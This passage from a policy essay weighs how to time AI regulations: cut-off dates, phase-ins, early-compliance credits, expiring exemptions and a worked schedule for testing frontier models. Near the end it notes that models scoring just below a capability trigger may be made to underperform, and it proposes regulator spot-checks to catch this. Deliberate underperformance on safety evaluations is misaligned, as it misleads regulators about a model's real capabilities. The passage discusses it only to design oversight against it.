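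A cut-off date set in the past can be unfair to people who were about to qualify. Nash cites a newspaper interview with a man who had worked on a New England fishing boat for eleven years and hoped to buy his own. Under a quota system, he might have had to buy his way into the fishery. Similarly, a start-up that spent two years on a product and launched it a day after the cut-off would have to compete with an older, exempt product. Ending the exemption after a year or two would limit that disadvantage.

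Nash's main worry is that after a few retrospective allocations, people will start to expect the next one. They may then change their behaviour based on guesses about the criteria, or lobby for criteria that favour them. Nash concludes that governments have to keep changing the criteria unpredictably for the method to keep working.

That would be hard to defend in AI law, where firms need to know what the rules are. It is probably also less necessary, because an AI developer can't release a model it hasn't finished, whereas a fishing company can catch more fish every year in case a quota is coming. A government could therefore announce that its cut-off will always be the day it publishes a proposal. Some firms would hurry when they heard a proposal was coming, but they wouldn't yet know what rules they were trying to avoid.

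The alternative is to give existing systems no exemption. According to Reed Smith, the EU's data protection authorities objected to the AI Act's exemption for existing systems in 2021 and raised the same objection to the Omnibus. For duties that cost about the same for old and new products, such as incident reporting, having no exemption is simpler and gives companies no reason to rush products out before a cut-off date.

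### Credits and gradual phase-ins

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins studied the rush to buy trucks before the 2007 pollution standards. They suggest that regulators could prevent the sudden price rise that causes early buying by phasing standards in or giving credits for early compliance, but they did not test either remedy.

A phase-in reduces the benefit of buying slightly early. If a rule adds $8,000 to the price of a truck on one day, a company saves $8,000 by buying the day before. If the rule adds $2,000 a year for four years, buying the day before an increase saves only $2,000. A company that needs a truck after the last increase would have to buy it more than three years early to avoid the full $8,000.

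Phasing in a rule gives weaker protection until the full requirement applies, and it works only for duties that can be increased gradually, such as the Basel III capital ratio or a set of tests for AI models.

Rules that depend on a firm's size can create a similar jump when the firm grows. The European Union responded in the Omnibus by extending some relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category, and by giving them a lower maximum fine. This helps growing firms, but mostly moves the jump to a larger firm size.

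A credit gives a firm that complies early an allowance to use later. For example, a manufacturer that sells a cleaner truck a year before the deadline could sell one with an older engine a year after it. Total pollution stays about the same, and buyers have less reason to rush to buy before the deadline because some older engines remain available.

Most AI risks can't be offset like this, because testing one model carefully doesn't make an untested model safer. A better reward is to accept tests done before the duty starts, so that developers don't have to repeat them. Regulators could also reward early compliance with faster service. The Omnibus gives smaller firms priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under supervision, and firms that comply early could get similar priority.

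Credits can also reward firms for what they would have done anyway. Several developers published safety frameworks long before California required them, so a credit for early publication would have changed little. This is a minor problem if the reward is a place in a queue, but a serious one if it excuses the firm from a later duty.

### Exemptions that expire and reviews that tighten

An end date turns an exemption into extra time to comply, as the AI Act does for public authorities' older high-risk systems.

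A lot depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. The Commission's five-year power to change the compute threshold renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends. Automatic renewal is sensible for a power that regulators will keep needing. An exemption should instead end unless legislators vote to renew it, so that those who want to keep it have to make their case in public.

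Legislators can still give in to pressure and postpone an end date, as they have done repeatedly for medical devices. The date is more likely to hold if it falls when firms would normally replace the product, because fewer of them will then need an extension.

Scheduled reviews can help a rule keep up with technology during a long lead time, but the AI Act's reviews of its bans can't add new bans without an amendment. Legislators added the 2026 bans to a bill that was mostly about delay and simplification. The Council's position added them to the Commission's proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

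A review is much more useful if the reviewer can act on it. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list. But Article 7 is in a section that the Omnibus postponed, so on a literal reading the Commission can't use it before December 2027. Another part of the Omnibus dates the power from August 2024, which suggests that it can. A legislature that wants the option to tighten a rule before it applies should have the power to amend take effect before the duties do.

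The review also has to come early. If a change needs three to six months of parliamentary scrutiny and firms then need six months to adapt, the regulator has to adopt the change nine to twelve months before the duty starts. If the law gives a lead time of only a year, the regulator has to do this almost immediately after the law is adopted. Legislators can save time by writing two versions of a requirement into the law and letting the regulator choose between them.

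### A schedule for testing frontier models

The schedule below applies these designs to an invented law. Under this law, a developer must test a frontier model before release to see whether it could substantially help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The law covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and any others the regulator adds because of their test results. Internal use counts as release once people outside the testing team have access to the model.

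| Month from adoption | What happens | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | The government publishes the bill. Only models already released can qualify for extra time. | A hurried release gains nothing. |
| 0 | The legislature adopts the law, with a basic test method in an annex. | Developers have usable instructions from the first day. |
| 1 | Developers register their models and start keeping test records. Fines for false information begin. | This takes little preparation, and the regulator learns how many models it has to supervise. |
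| 3 | Developers must test new models before release, using the annex or a method at least as thorough. | Developers need time to adapt their tests, but they don't have to wait for a standard. |
| 6 | Fines for missing or careless tests begin. The regulator is due to publish common tests. | Three months should be enough to settle what counts as an adequate test. |
| 8 | Common tests become compulsory, if the regulator published them on time. | Developers need about two months to set them up. |
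| 9 | Latest start for the common tests. If there are none, the annex becomes compulsory. | Late work by the regulator can't postpone the duty indefinitely. |
| 10 | The regulator chooses between two levels of strictness written into the law. | It has seven months of results, and developers get two months' notice. |
| 12 | Independent testers must check every result. The chosen level applies, and extra time for older models ends. | Testers need most of a year to hire and train staff. |

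Starting the first tests in month 3 is the most important choice. By then, models' time horizons may be 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as when the rule was adopted, and by month 12 they may be 3.3 to 10 times as long. If none of the duties applied until independent testers were available, developers could release several generations of models without any required tests.

The early tests will be uneven because developers can choose their own methods, and some may choose easy ones. The fines that begin in month 6 should therefore cover breaches that started in month 3 and haven't been corrected. The regulator can use the early results when it writes the common tests.

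A capability trigger covers the case where progress is faster than expected. If a model reaches a set score before month 12, its developer needs an independent check before releasing it. The regulator should test a sample of models itself, including some that scored just below the trigger, because their developers have the strongest reason to make them underperform.

Older models get extra time only because testers will be scarce, and the newest models should usually be tested first. Models released between the bill's publication and month 3 get no extra time, so their developers have to test them by month 3.

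Developers that pay for an independent check before month 12 don't have to repeat it unless they substantially change the model. This also spreads the testers' work over the year.

Nine dates would be too many for a law covering thousands of employers, but the few companies that train frontier models can manage them. Month 12 is the riskiest date because it depends on testers the developers don't control. If there aren't enough testers by then, the regulator should assign those available to the most capable models and let the other developers rely on their own tests until a tester is free.
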